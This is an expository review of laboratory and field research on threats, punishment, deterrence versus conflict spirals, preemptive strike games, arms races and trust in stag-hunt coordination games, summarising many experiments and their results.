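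In both games, bargaining went worse once players began to use their power. Hornstein's bargainers were less likely to agree if they opened with threats or if one of them punished the other. Michener and Cohen's bargainers reached fewer agreements and exchanged more bids, and their threats and attacks tended to go with counterthreats and counterattacks. A large punishment may deter while it stays in reserve and start a spiral once somebody uses it, in which case the deterrence and spiral models would describe different stages of the same dispute.

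In an experiment by Horai and Tedeschi (1969), which Michelini also describes, people played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The opponent sometimes threatened to deduct 4, 8 or 16 points unless they cooperated, and carried out the threat after 10, 50 or 90 percent of refusals. People complied more when the penalty was larger or more certain, as deterrence theory predicts. But in several experiments of this type, people who faced large and credible penalties often cooperated less in the rounds without a threat.

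### Fewer attacks, poorer agreements

A negotiation can also go badly without anyone attacking. Suppose a buyer cares mostly about the delivery date and a seller mostly about the price. Both do better if the buyer pays more for early delivery. But they will find this deal only if they tell each other what matters to them, and either could use that information to exploit the other.

*Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert, 1998) examined how punitive capability affects negotiators with cooperative or individualistic motives. When punitive capability was high, cooperative negotiators trusted each other less, revealed less about their preferences and priorities, and reached agreements worth less to the two sides together. It made no difference to individualistic negotiators, presumably because they had little trust to lose. A second experiment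 suggested that cooperative negotiators did worse because larger punitive capabilities made them more inclined to avoid conflict. The samples were small (41 and 21), so the lack of an effect on individualistic negotiators is less certain than the effect on cooperative ones.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the experiments on bilateral deterrence, because Lawler and colleagues measured how often players hurt each other, while De Dreu and colleagues measured how good a deal they made. Negotiators who avoid conflict probably punish less too, so the same caution could look like successful deterrence in Lawler's experiments and a failed negotiation in De Dreu's. Lawler also told his players to ignore the other side's interests, which made them individualists, and had them bargain over an issue with no hidden joint gain. His design therefore left out the people and the kind of deal that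 larger punishments seem to harm most.

One experiment partly supported both theories. In *Coercive Power And Concession Making in Bilateral Negotiation* (1995), people negotiated by computer with an opponent that was really a program. Each side had high, moderate or low coercive power. People with more power sent more threats, which fits the idea that having a weapon tempts people to use it. As deterrence theory predicts, people lowered their demands more when the opponent was powerful, but only if the opponent sent threats rather than promises. People threatened less and conceded more when the two sides had equal power than when one side was stronger, which matches Lawler's results.

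Experiments also differ in whether punishing hurts the punisher. Oliver (1984), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives*, noticed that in studies where punishment hampered cooperation, it usually hurt the punisher too, for example by ending the game early. Her examples include the trucking game and Froman and Cohen's attempt to confirm its result with a different game. When Pruitt and Gleason (1978) let players in a version of the trucking game fine each other for putting up a gate, cooperation increased. Players could use the fine to object to the gate without holding up traffic themselves.

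A punishment that costs the punisher more is less tempting to use but also less believable. John Harsanyi made this argument in 1962, and Michelini cites later experiments in which people threatened and punished less when doing so cost them more. Melvin Guyer and Anatol Rapoport's two-by-two threat game is built around this difficulty. The player who does badly under the normal outcome can protest only by making a move that lowers both players' pay. If the other player doesn't give way, both have lost money for nothing.

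### How the target reads a threat

A threat gives its target a financial reason to comply and also reveals something about the person who made it. A worker whose employer threatens to dock her pay may conclude that the employer doesn't trust her and work less out of resentment. *When Punishment Fails* (Houser, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment designed to separate these two effects.

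An "investor" and a "trustee" each began with $10. The investor sent some of this money to the trustee, the experimenter tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to send back. The investor also asked for a particular amount back. In one treatment, the investor could set a $4 fine, which the trustee would pay to the experimenter for returning less than that. In the other treatment, a draw of envelopes from a box determined which half of the trustees faced the same fine. Their investors didn't learn about the fines until the trustees had decided, and the trustees knew this, so a trustee who resented the fine had no reason to blame the investor.

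The same fine can be severe or weak depending on the request. If an investor sends $2 and asks for $3 back, a trustee who keeps everything saves $3 but pays a $4 fine. If the investor sends $10 and asks for $20, a trustee who keeps everything is $16 ahead after paying the fine. Houser and colleagues called the fine severe when the request was under $8 and weak otherwise. Most of their analysis covers only requests that would leave the trustee with at least half of the pair's money.

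| | No fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Small request (severe fine): returned at least what the investor asked for | 23% | 69% |
| Large request (weak fine): returned nothing | 25% | 46% |

Without a fine, more than half of the trustees sent back some money, but less than the investor wanted. With a fine, this partial cooperation became the least common choice. Most trustees facing a severe fine returned the full amount, while nearly half of those facing a weak one kept everything. Houser and colleagues think that a fine leads people to consider what would pay best instead of what would be decent. If so, a small punishment can be worse than none, because people stop considering what is decent but can still earn more by not complying.

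It made little difference whether the investor or the envelopes had imposed the fine. With weak fines, 43 percent of trustees returned nothing when the investor had chosen the fine and 50 percent when the envelopes had. With severe fines, 72 and 65 percent, respectively, paid in full. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people resented a deliberate threat more. In an earlier experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), trustees returned 30 percent of the tripled money to investors who imposed a fine and 48 percent to investors who could have imposed one but didn't. This seemed to show such resentment, but the investors who imposed fines had also sent less money.

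These trustees met their investor once and could retaliate only by keeping the money. In a dispute where both sides can punish, the target has to guess what the threatener will do next, and knowing the threatener's intentions helps much more with that than it helped a trustee making a single decision. The result is a good reason not to assume that resentment explains every failed threat, but it doesn't rule out resentment as a cause of spirals.

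People seem to care whether the demand behind a threat is fair. In Michelini's prisoner's dilemma experiment, a threat increased cooperation only when the threatener had earlier lost out. The data from Houser and colleagues show a similar pattern. Among trustees whose fine came from the envelopes, those who had received a fair request returned about 32 percent of the tripled money, while those whose investor had asked for more than an equal split returned about 12 percent. But only 12 trustees were in the second group, and a $4 fine is a weaker incentive against a larger demand, so unfairness may not fully explain the difference.

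People sometimes retaliate even when a punishment is fair. Oliver cites an earlier experiment of her own in which people retaliated against punishment they deserved, and studies by others in which people retaliated when they had nothing to gain from it and when it would not prevent another attack. In her 1984 experiment, she examined how retaliation affects a group that needs punishments to hold together.

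Oliver's game had four weak players and one strong player, who was secretly working for her. The strong player could form a partnership with any one weak player and share $2, or all four weak players could join together and share the $2. The strong player can lure a weak player away by offering a little more than the 50 cents each would get from an equal split among the four. In principle the bribe could rise to almost $2, because the strong player would rather keep a few cents than get nothing. An incentive to keep the weak players together therefore has to outweigh a temptation of up to $1.50.

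A punishment of $1.50 would be enough, because the group has to use it only on the one player who defects, and it costs nobody anything if the threat works. A reward would have to go to everyone who stayed loyal, at a total cost of $6, three times the prize. In general, with *m* weak players and a prize of *P*, the punishment needed is *P*(*m* − 1)/*m*, and the total reward needed is *m* times as large.

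Fifty-four groups of four played the game with low, medium or high rewards and low, medium or high punishments available. As Oliver had predicted, the punishments significantly increased cooperation and the rewards did not. But having punishments available also harmed many groups by raising the risk that one punishment would lead to another. She concluded that groups in this position need punishments to enforce cooperation, but that the same punishments undermine it.

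Threats are more believable if people sometimes punish when it gains them nothing. Someone who cared only about money would not pay to punish an opponent after the damage was done, and an opponent who knew this could ignore the threat. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) model how anger can make threats credible. If a refusal would make a player angry enough to pay for revenge, the opponent has reason to take the threat seriously. People who expect more also have more to be angry about when they don't get it. This fits the results in *Credible Threats*, where messages changed what players expected to earn and made costly punishment more likely.

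Anger therefore supports both the deterrence and spiral models. It deters by giving the other side a reason to comply. But if the other side refuses anyway, perhaps because it didn't believe the threat or thought the demand unfair, the angry player carries out a punishment that no longer serves any purpose, and the target may become angry too.

### Disputes outside the laboratory

In most of these games, the experimenter fixes how much harm each player can do, but outside the laboratory, the loser of an argument can get a weapon. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, by Benard, Berg and Mize, recounts a dispute in Corsica in the 1850s. A small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then with a knife, and lost both to him. The small man then borrowed a rifle, returned and shot the larger man dead. Benard and colleagues suspected that people's ability to arm themselves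 might explain why laboratory studies often find that aggression deters people, while studies of crime find that aggressive people are more often victims themselves. They predicted that aggression would deter opponents for whom arming was expensive and provoke those who could arm cheaply.

Two experiments tested this with simulated partners, who were either aggressive or deferential. Players competed for 50 points and could pay to increase their chance of winning a fight. If one player challenged and the other gave way, the challenger took the 50 points. If both challenged, the winner got the 50 points and the loser lost 100.

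Aggression deterred people when arming was expensive, as expected, and also when it was cheap. Deterrence failed only at a cost in between. The result for cheap arms may be related to the payoffs. If evenly matched players each win half of their fights, each loses an average of 25 points per fight, while a player who gives way loses nothing. A player needs a two-in-three chance of winning to break even, so matching an aggressive opponent's strength is not enough to make fighting worthwhile. This doesn't explain why deterrence failed at the middle cost, and the experiments leave the disagreement between findings from the laboratory and the street largely unresolved.

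*What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest comparison with real conflicts between states. It uses written histories of 475 international crises since 1918, with events coded by experts and by a large language model. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict how much of a crisis was still to come, given what had happened so far, whereas many earlier researchers had decided in advance which acts were escalatory. An act counts as escalatory if it raises that prediction and de-escalatory if it lowers it.

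Their results don't match either model in its classic form. Crises tended to last longer after ultimatums, broken-off negotiations, mobilizations and weapons tests. If showing resolve made opponents back down, these crises should have ended sooner. But crises tended to end soon after intense fighting, retreats and large gains of territory, which doesn't fit well with the idea that violence leads to more violence. New military alliances and changes of political leadership went with longer crises.

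Douglass and colleagues think theories of war as bargaining do better. In these theories, two states fight partly because they disagree about who would win, and a decisive battle ends the disagreement. A new alliance increases the disagreement by making the outcome harder to predict.

These are correlations, and some of them would appear even if neither deterrence nor provocation had any effect. States usually mobilize before they fight, so mobilizations tend to come early in a crisis whether or not they frighten anyone. Surrenders come late because they usually end the fighting. Length is also an odd measure of escalation here, because it is counted in sentences of the written history that describe at least one coded event. A crisis therefore counts as long if its historians had a lot to report, and a quick, bloody conquest can count as de-escalation.

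The data also omit the cases in which deterrence worked best, since a state that never dares to start a crisis doesn't appear among the 475. They may also obscure some spirals. Douglass and colleagues suggest that if decisive violence leads to more violence, it may do so years later, after the losing side has regrouped. The data would then show two separate crises, the first of which ended soon after the fighting.

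## Striking first out of fear, and arming beforehand

Most bargainers in these experiments could gain by punishing each other. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a kind of stag hunt in which nobody can make money by attacking, so fear is the obvious reason to attack.

### One button each

Two strangers start with 1,500 yen each and have 60 seconds to decide whether to press a button on their screens. If neither presses, both keep everything. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen and makes the other lose 1,000. Pressing first also disables the other player's button, so they can't retaliate.

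| | Player A ends with | Player B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | 1,500 yen | 1,500 yen |
| A presses first | 1,400 yen | 500 yen |
| B presses first | 500 yen | 1,400 yen |

No outcome leaves either player with more than 1,500 yen, so two players who trusted each other would not attack. But a player who expects an attack does better to attack first. Almost everyone who attacked pressed within the first second, so when both players try to attack, each wins the race about half the time and can expect 950 yen, the average of 1,400 for winning and 500 for losing.

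Let *p* be the chance that the other player attacks. Holding back is then worth 1,500 − 1,000*p* on average, and attacking is worth 1,400 − 450*p*. Attacking is better once *p* passes 2/11, or about 18 percent, so a fairly modest suspicion is enough to justify a strike.

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi's *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports that almost half of the players attacked. They may have done so out of fear, but a player could also attack to beat the other one, giving up 100 yen to finish 900 yen ahead. To separate fear from spite, Simunovic and colleagues also ran a one-sided version in which only one of the two players could attack. That player had nothing to fear but could still give up 100 yen to hurt the other, and only 1 of 26 did.

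Because the sample was so small, the true rate of one-sided attacks could be as high as 20 percent, but it is unlikely to be close to half. The control also rules out the possibility that people pressed the button just because it was there, since both versions had one. It is less conclusive about spite. Hurting someone who can't hurt you feels like bullying and is harder to excuse than hurting someone who could press the same button, so the two-sided game may have given some spiteful players an excuse to attack.

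### Giving frightened players another way out

Attackers who only want to be safe should prefer an option that protects them without ruining anyone. *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017) tested this with American, Chinese and Japanese students. After the main game, players who had pressed the red button could switch to a blue one, which cost both players the same small amount. More than half of the attackers in each country switched. In the whole Chinese sample, 15 percent stayed with the red button against a Japanese opponent, as did 24 percent of the whole Japanese sample against a Chinese one. Most attacks were therefore defensive, but these figures allow for more hostility than 1 in 26 does.

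Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) objected that a choice offered after the game may not reflect what players were thinking during it, so they built the alternative into the game. Each player began with 500 points and had three options. Attacking cost 100 points and took 400 from the other player, defending cost 100 points and blocked any attack, and keeping cost nothing but left the player open to attack. They also removed the race to attack first, so if both players attacked, both ended with zero.

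Attacking in this game gives no protection, and it leaves the attacker with 100 points less than keeping would, whatever the other player does. Only about 13 percent of the 1,153 Japanese participants attacked, while well over 40 percent defended. The drop from nearly half in the original study is what one would expect if most of the attackers there were trying to protect themselves, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

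Fear can't explain the remaining 13 percent unless they misunderstood the rules, because they gave up money to hurt a stranger without becoming any safer. The 500 points were worth only 100 yen, less than a dollar, and some people may have clicked carelessly. The defenders mostly bought protection they didn't need. Taking a sure 400 points is better than risking an attack only if the chance of an attack is above 25 percent, about twice the actual rate.

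### Who is on the other side

Players in the original experiment knew nothing about their opponents. In real disputes, people usually know at least which side the other person belongs to, and psychologists have long found that people favor their own group even when the grouping is trivial. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic writes that she had therefore expected players to attack members of their own group less often.

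Neither experiment found that players attacked the other group significantly more often than their own. In the 2013 experiment, 32 percent attacked a member of the other group and 29 percent a member of their own, a difference well within chance. The 2017 study repeated the test with 176 students at Hokkaido University, whom the experimenters divided by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Players now started with 1,000 yen, and a victim lost 500. The attack rate was 19.3 percent against both groups, or 17 of 88 players in each case. The students did identify slightly more with their own group, so the division had some effect on them. But the researchers had planned the study to detect a gap of 20 percentage points and could have missed a smaller one.

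Jing and colleagues grouped players by nationality, which, unlike a taste in painting, can carry a history of war. The 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students each played three opponents, one from each country, and saw only each opponent's national flag. Chinese students attacked Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than fellow Chinese, and attacked American opponents 12 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese opponents 25 points more often than fellow Japanese, and attacked American opponents 11 points more often. American students attacked all three nationalities at nearly the same rate.

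Jing and colleagues also asked the students what share of each nationality they expected to attack them.

| | Americans | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students expected attacks from | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Chinese students expected attacks from | 46% | 34% | 45% |
| Japanese students expected attacks from | 57% | 62% | 56% |

In all three countries, people who expected more attacks were more likely to attack. Fear explains the Chinese students' choices fairly well, because they expected noticeably more attacks from foreigners. It explains the Japanese students' choices less well, because they expected only 6 points more aggression from Chinese than from fellow Japanese but attacked the Chinese 25 points more often. Some of that difference probably came from dislike.

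Players also had surprisingly high expectations of being attacked. With this study's payoffs, and again assuming an even race, attacking makes financial sense once the expected chance of being attacked passes 25 percent for the Americans, 20 percent for the Chinese and 18 percent for the Japanese. The average expectation was above the threshold in all nine cases, so a player who held the average belief and cared only about money would have attacked everybody. Jing and colleagues noticed that people often attacked less than they expected others to, and suggested that fairness or morality held them back. But they asked about expectations only after the game, when someone who had just attacked had a reason to say that everyone else would have done the same.

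In a second study, 127 American adults watched one of two CNN interviews about economic ties between the United States and China, then played against a Chinese and a Japanese opponent. Those who watched the gloomier interview attacked the Chinese opponent 13 points more often than the Japanese one. Among those who watched the more hopeful interview, the gap was 3 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that news coverage can change how readily people strike, although the difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance. The gloomier interview seems to have worked by making people angry about China's rise, and it didn't significantly reduce their trust in the Chinese people or government. Anger and fear may be harder to separate in a national rivalry than between strangers.

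Kashihara and Shimizu randomly told participants that their opponent was either Japanese or an immigrant. They had preregistered the prediction that people would defend more against immigrants.

| Opponent | Attacked | Defended | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 13.6% | 41.5% | 44.9% |
| Immigrant | 13.0% | 47.8% | 39.2% |

The six-point difference in defending was in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.031). Because the researchers were testing both attack and defense, they had committed to a threshold of 0.025, so they reported that the data did not support the hypothesis. The difference may still be real. The label had no visible effect on attacks, and "immigrant" is vague enough that participants may have pictured very different people.

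### Groups that strike

Governments usually decide in groups, so it matters whether groups strike more readily than individuals. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play alone or in teams of three, against a lone player or another team. Each player started with 500 yen. An attack cost each person on the attacking side 100 yen and each person on the other side 400 yen. Players had five minutes to decide, and teammates could talk in private.

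Mifune and colleagues expected people to fear groups and therefore to attack them more. They report the attack rates in a chart, but their test statistics imply the following numbers.

| Attacker | Opponent | Sides that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| One person | Three people | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Three people | One person | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Three people | Three people | 22 of 50 (44%) |

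The teams that faced a lone player attacked far more than anyone else, and the lone players they faced attacked least. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the teams had more to lose, since a successful attack on a team destroyed 1,200 yen in total and an attack on one person only 400. They also suggest that the teams wrongly expected a lone player to panic. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the behavior of teams that faced other teams, which stood to lose the same 1,200 yen but attacked much less. A one-sided version, in which the lone player had no button, would have shown whether the teams were frightened or bullying, but the experiment didn't include one.

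In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) found that players in a group version of the game reported intense fear and hope when they faced a potential threat, but their readiness to strike did not change. This suggests that studies using these games should measure emotion and behavior separately.

The size of the payoffs doesn't predict attack rates well across studies either. By the same reasoning as before, an 18 percent chance of being attacked justifies a strike in the original game, compared with 33 percent in the Klee and Kandinsky version and 40 percent in the team version. Attacks should have been rarest in the team version, but 42 percent of lone players attacked each other in it, compared with 19 percent of the Klee and Kandinsky players. Five minutes of thinking about the danger, after a rehearsal in which every player had been hit, may have made these lone players more afraid.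 Such comparisons are only suggestive, because players weren't randomly assigned to the studies.

### Buying weapons before deciding

In the preemptive strike game, every player is armed from the start and the game ends in about a second. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) extends the same situation over many rounds. Players accumulated earnings and could "deactivate" each other at any point. A deactivated player lost everything earned so far, earned much less afterwards and could no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four treatments to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it, and up to 80 percent struck. Mutual trust could reduce the hostility considerably.

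Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, let players decide how heavily to arm. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the strike wiped out the other player's lottery earnings and cut the value of later ones by 90 percent. If the striker had fewer, only the striker suffered these losses. If the two had equal numbers, both did.

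Equal armament therefore stands for mutually assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a first strike. A player with more rockets can launch a first strike that the other side can't answer. Nobody can make money from the rockets, so standard game theory predicts that players who care only about money would never buy one or strike.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets |
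|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Players don't see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

When players could see each other's rockets, arms deterred attack as long as the two sides stayed level. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, and neither player struck. In the other 17 pairs, a single missed purchase gave one player a lead at some point. Thirteen of those leaders struck, nine of them immediately.

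A player in the lead is safe for the moment, so these strikes were a precaution against falling behind later. They could also save money, because a strike cost less than two more rockets. But three of the thirteen strikes came in the last round, with no later rounds to fear, so fear can't explain them and they look more like spite. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) later studied a motive related to the fear of falling behind, using a game where a rising power makes offers to a declining one, which may prefer to fight before it gets weaker.

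Hiding the rockets reduced strikes sharply. In 16 of the pairs that couldn't see each other's stocks, one player had more rockets than the other, but none of these leaders struck, since they couldn't know they were ahead. All three strikes in this version destroyed both players, and one was a mistake. Players still bought about as many rockets as before. When Abbink and colleagues asked why, 82 percent of those who had armed in the first two versions said they wanted insurance against being deactivated, and fewer than 5 percent said they had armed in order to strike. Yet someone struck in 16 of those 58 pairs. People may have given the more flattering reason, but many probably did buy rockets for safety and then found a use for them, which is a small-scale example of the security dilemma.

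A permanent imbalance led to more attacks, as Lawler predicted for unequal power. Nine of the 30 players given a head start of half a rocket struck in the first round, before the other side had done anything. A wide gap seemed safer than a narrow one. Fifteen of the 21 strikes happened when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A single purchase can reverse a narrow lead but not a wide one. However, pairs that survived longer had more time to open a wide gap, so peace may have caused some of the gaps.

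In the trading version, players with the same imbalance also bargained over AU$7 each round, and a strike ended the bargaining for good. Strikes fell from 70 to 27 percent. Most agreements were equal splits, and peaceful pairs failed to agree only 4 times in 228. Trade gave a potential attacker something to lose, but it also let two anxious people repeatedly see each other behave reasonably, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the money.

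### When weapons make war more destructive

A rocket in this experiment determines who survives a strike but doesn't make the strike any worse. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues studied weapons that make conflict worse. They had 108 students compete in pairs for a prize of 100 experimental dollars per round. Each player first bought between 0 and 5 units of arms at 10 dollars each and saw what the other had bought. If both then chose peace, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms and paid for those arms again every round. If either chose conflict, a random draw weighted by their arms permanently gave one of them the whole remaining prize.

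In one treatment, conflict destroyed 10 dollars of the prize however well armed the players were. In another, it destroyed 10 dollars for every unit either player had bought. If both players buy three units and the match lasts four rounds, the average length, each player earns 20 dollars a round by keeping the peace, or 80 dollars in total.

| | Peace | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction fixed | 80 | 150 |
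| Destruction grows with arms | 80 | 50 |

Players chose conflict 72.4 percent of the time when destruction was fixed and 37.5 percent of the time when it grew with arms. Since one player was enough to start a fight, about 61 percent of pairs would still fight when destruction grew with arms if partners chose independently, compared with 92 percent when it was fixed.

The destruction from fighting, rather than the stock of arms itself, deterred players. Players in the more peaceful treatment bought fewer units of arms, 3.03 on average against 3.85. When destruction grew with arms, better-armed players were no more or less likely to choose conflict. The result supports the deterrence model in that people fought less when fighting was more destructive. It is weaker evidence about fear, because the winner took the whole prize, which gave players a financial reason to attack.

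Tripling the price of arms raised the conflict rate from 37.5 to 55 percent in the treatment where destruction grew with arms. Smith and colleagues conclude that cheap weapons can promote peace. Expensive arms led to more conflict partly because peaceful players had to pay for their arms every round, while fighters paid only once. The experimenters also rounded losses up to zero, which made war less risky than it should have been. About 30 percent of results were losses when arms were expensive, so the effect of price is less certain than the effect of destruction.

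### Disarming one step at a time

In the preemptive strike game, players cannot respond to an attack, nor can they play again with more confidence once a peaceful minute has shown that the other player was harmless. The game can measure how readily people strike, but not how two strangers become enemies or partners. The psychologist Marc Pilisuk had been studying that question since the 1960s. He and Anatol Rapoport presented an early version of his method in *Stepwise disarmament and sudden destruction in a two-person game* (1964).

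In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, by Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, 64 pairs of male students played 55 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with many degrees of cooperation. Each player began every round with 20 tokens, called missiles for half of the pairs, and could turn any number of them into factories. For each token he converted, a player lost one unit and the other player gained two. If both converted everything, each earned 20 units. If one converted everything and the other nothing, the first lost 20 and the second gained 40.

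By the last five rounds, 26 pairs ("Doves") had almost completely disarmed, 17 ("Hawks") had almost completely refused to, and 21 were in between. The groups already differed in the first five rounds, when players in the eventual Dove pairs converted an average of 8.5 tokens per round and those in the eventual Hawk pairs converted 4.8. Players in Hawk pairs made some generous moves at the start but soon stopped when the other player didn't respond. In many Dove pairs, each player had gained at the other's expense at least once.

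Calling the tokens missiles made no difference to how many pairs disarmed, and five measures of personality predicted little on their own. One student who campaigned for disarmament in real life kept rearming treacherously, and explained that the chance of a big win was too good to pass up. The pace of the game mattered more. Pairs who started with a slow version, in which they converted tokens in 20 small steps, were more likely to become Doves than pairs who started with a single quick decision. Pilisuk and colleagues thought that the slower version gave people time to see that they were in the same predicament. They also considered that players given 20 chances to act might have disarmed out of boredom, since disarming was the only move available at first.

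In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) gave players a way to destroy each other, which these earlier pairs had lacked. Players could also ask to inspect the other side's weapons before the decisive move, but they often used the inspections to deceive. Some launched surprise attacks out of fear when an attack had virtually no chance of success. A calculating player would strike first only if doing so offered some protection, so these attackers were closer to Schelling's nervous householder than to his rational one.

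Pilisuk then replaced one player with a confederate who followed one of two fixed plans, either matching whatever the real player had done or being consistently conciliatory. Both plans moved people markedly toward disarmament. Unlike a real opponent, though, the confederate never got frightened or launched a surprise attack.

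## When peaceful players fail to trust each other

Two players can both prefer peace and still arm if each doubts that the other will hold back. The amount of doubt needed depends on the payoffs, and a player in a stag hunt can calculate it exactly.

### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two sides each choose between holding back and arming, with these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B arms |
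|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. A player who holds back has an expected payoff of 4*p*. One who arms gets 3 if the other holds back and 2 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. A player who is 60 percent sure that the other side will hold back does better to arm, even though both would be better off if neither did.

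A player with no idea what the other will do might assume that the other is equally likely to arm or hold back. The expected payoff is then 2.5 for arming and 2 for holding back, so arming is the risk-dominant choice.

The 2/3 threshold comes from comparing the losses from two mistakes. A player who holds back against an armed opponent loses 2 (getting 0 instead of 2), and one who arms against a peaceful opponent loses 1 (getting 3 instead of 4). The trust a player needs is the first loss divided by the sum of both, or 2/(2 + 1). A more valuable peace therefore helps only if it increases the loss from arming against a peaceful opponent. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 5 lowers the threshold to one half. But if prosperity also raises the payoff for arming against a peaceful neighbor from 3 to 4, the threshold stays at 2/3.

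### Playing without a word

*Communication In Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) reported an influential early test, which appeared in a journal in 1992. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) describes one of the games, in which each player earned 1,000 points if both chose a risky option. A player who chose the safe option earned 800 whatever the other did, and a player who took the risk alone earned nothing. Taking the risk is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 80 percent sure that the other will take it too. In the last 11 of 22 periods, no pair that played without messages took the risk together.

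Higher stakes might concentrate people's minds. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games that all required 80 percent trust but punished mistakes to different degrees. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, later put the payoffs on a common scale, where mutual arming is worth 0 and mutual restraint 1. (The experiments used neutral labels, but "arming" and "holding back" make them easier to compare.)

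| Cost of arming against a peaceful opponent | Cost of holding back against an armed one | Held back in period 1 | Held back in period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

The first row also includes players from a later study with equivalent payoffs. In all three games, fewer than 80 percent of players held back at the start, so those who armed earned more on average. Players had a stronger reason to notice this and switch to arming in games where mistakes cost more.

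But holding back also became riskier relative to arming as the stakes rose. The range of possible payoffs from holding back was about 1.5 times as wide as the range from arming in the mildest game, and 9 times as wide in the harshest. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that varied the stakes and this ratio separately. Changing the ratio had a sharp effect on choices, while raising the stakes alone had none. People may therefore have armed in the harshest game because the payoffs from arming varied less, and not because they learned faster.

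Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight stag-hunt experiments with 970 players. Restraint was more common when it required less trust, but risk dominance poorly predicted what a particular group would do. In some sessions everyone held back by the eighth period even though arming was risk-dominant, and in others nobody did.

Results for games with the same 2/3 threshold as the example above vary just as much. In one ten-person session in the pooled data, players held back 90 percent of the time in both the first and the eighth period. Charness's players held back 40 percent of the time in a game without messages. In a new experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, 44 percent held back in the first period and 10 percent in the fifteenth.

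Players in that new experiment faced 16 stag hunts on one screen, and this seems to have made them warier. When a game with a threshold of 62 percent was one of the 16, restraint in it fell from 47 to 20 percent over the session. Among other players who faced only that game, restraint became more common with experience. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that the crowded screen was harder to think about, but a single game with five options instead of two produced much the same behavior as the simple version. People's behavior in one dispute may depend on which other disputes they face at the same time.

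### Whether a bad history carries over

Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, tested whether people who have learned to distrust each other in one game still do in the next. They put 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh into groups of ten and paired them at random within the group each round. After about 30 rounds the payoffs changed, and after another 30 or so they changed back.

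Only the reward for arming against someone who holds back changed. Mutual restraint always paid 20 cents, mutual arming 10, and holding back alone nothing. With a reward of 15 cents for arming alone, the game is the stag hunt in the table above with every payoff multiplied by five. At 25 cents, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Other groups switched between rewards of 10 and 30 cents. The game at 10 cents is a stag hunt that requires only 50 percent trust, and at 30 cents it is a harsher prisoner's dilemma.

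Players' earlier experience had surprisingly little effect on their later choices. Those who began with the 30-cent prisoner's dilemma held back in 11 percent of their choices. When the reward fell to 10 cents, 90 percent of them held back in the next round, and the rate over the whole stage was 99 percent. Groups that had almost always held back in the easy stag hunt dropped to 40 percent in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and averaged 7 percent over the stage.

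Groups differed widely in the harder stag hunt, which had a 2/3 threshold. When they first played it, six of the eight groups held back between 71 and 97 percent of the time, although arming was risk-dominant. The other two held back 9 and 24 percent of the time. The group at 9 percent had already played the prisoner's dilemma, and its members expected only 37 percent of the others to hold back, so a bad precedent may have carried over. The group at 24 percent had no such history, yet its rate fell sharply from an initial 70 percent.

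This is some evidence against the idea that past hostility permanently damages a relationship. The players seem to have blamed the payoffs for each other's earlier behavior, and expected better once the payoffs improved. But Duffy and Fehr's design made this easy. The two payoff tables appeared in different colors, nobody knew which of the nine others had betrayed them, and everyone saw the change at the same moment, whereas rival governments rarely get a public announcement that their incentives have changed.

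### When to believe a promise

Letting players talk is the obvious remedy if both want the same outcome. Cooper and colleagues let players announce which option they intended to take, without binding them to it. Without messages, no pairs had both players take the risk. This rose to 53 percent of pairs when one player sent a message and about 90 percent when both did.

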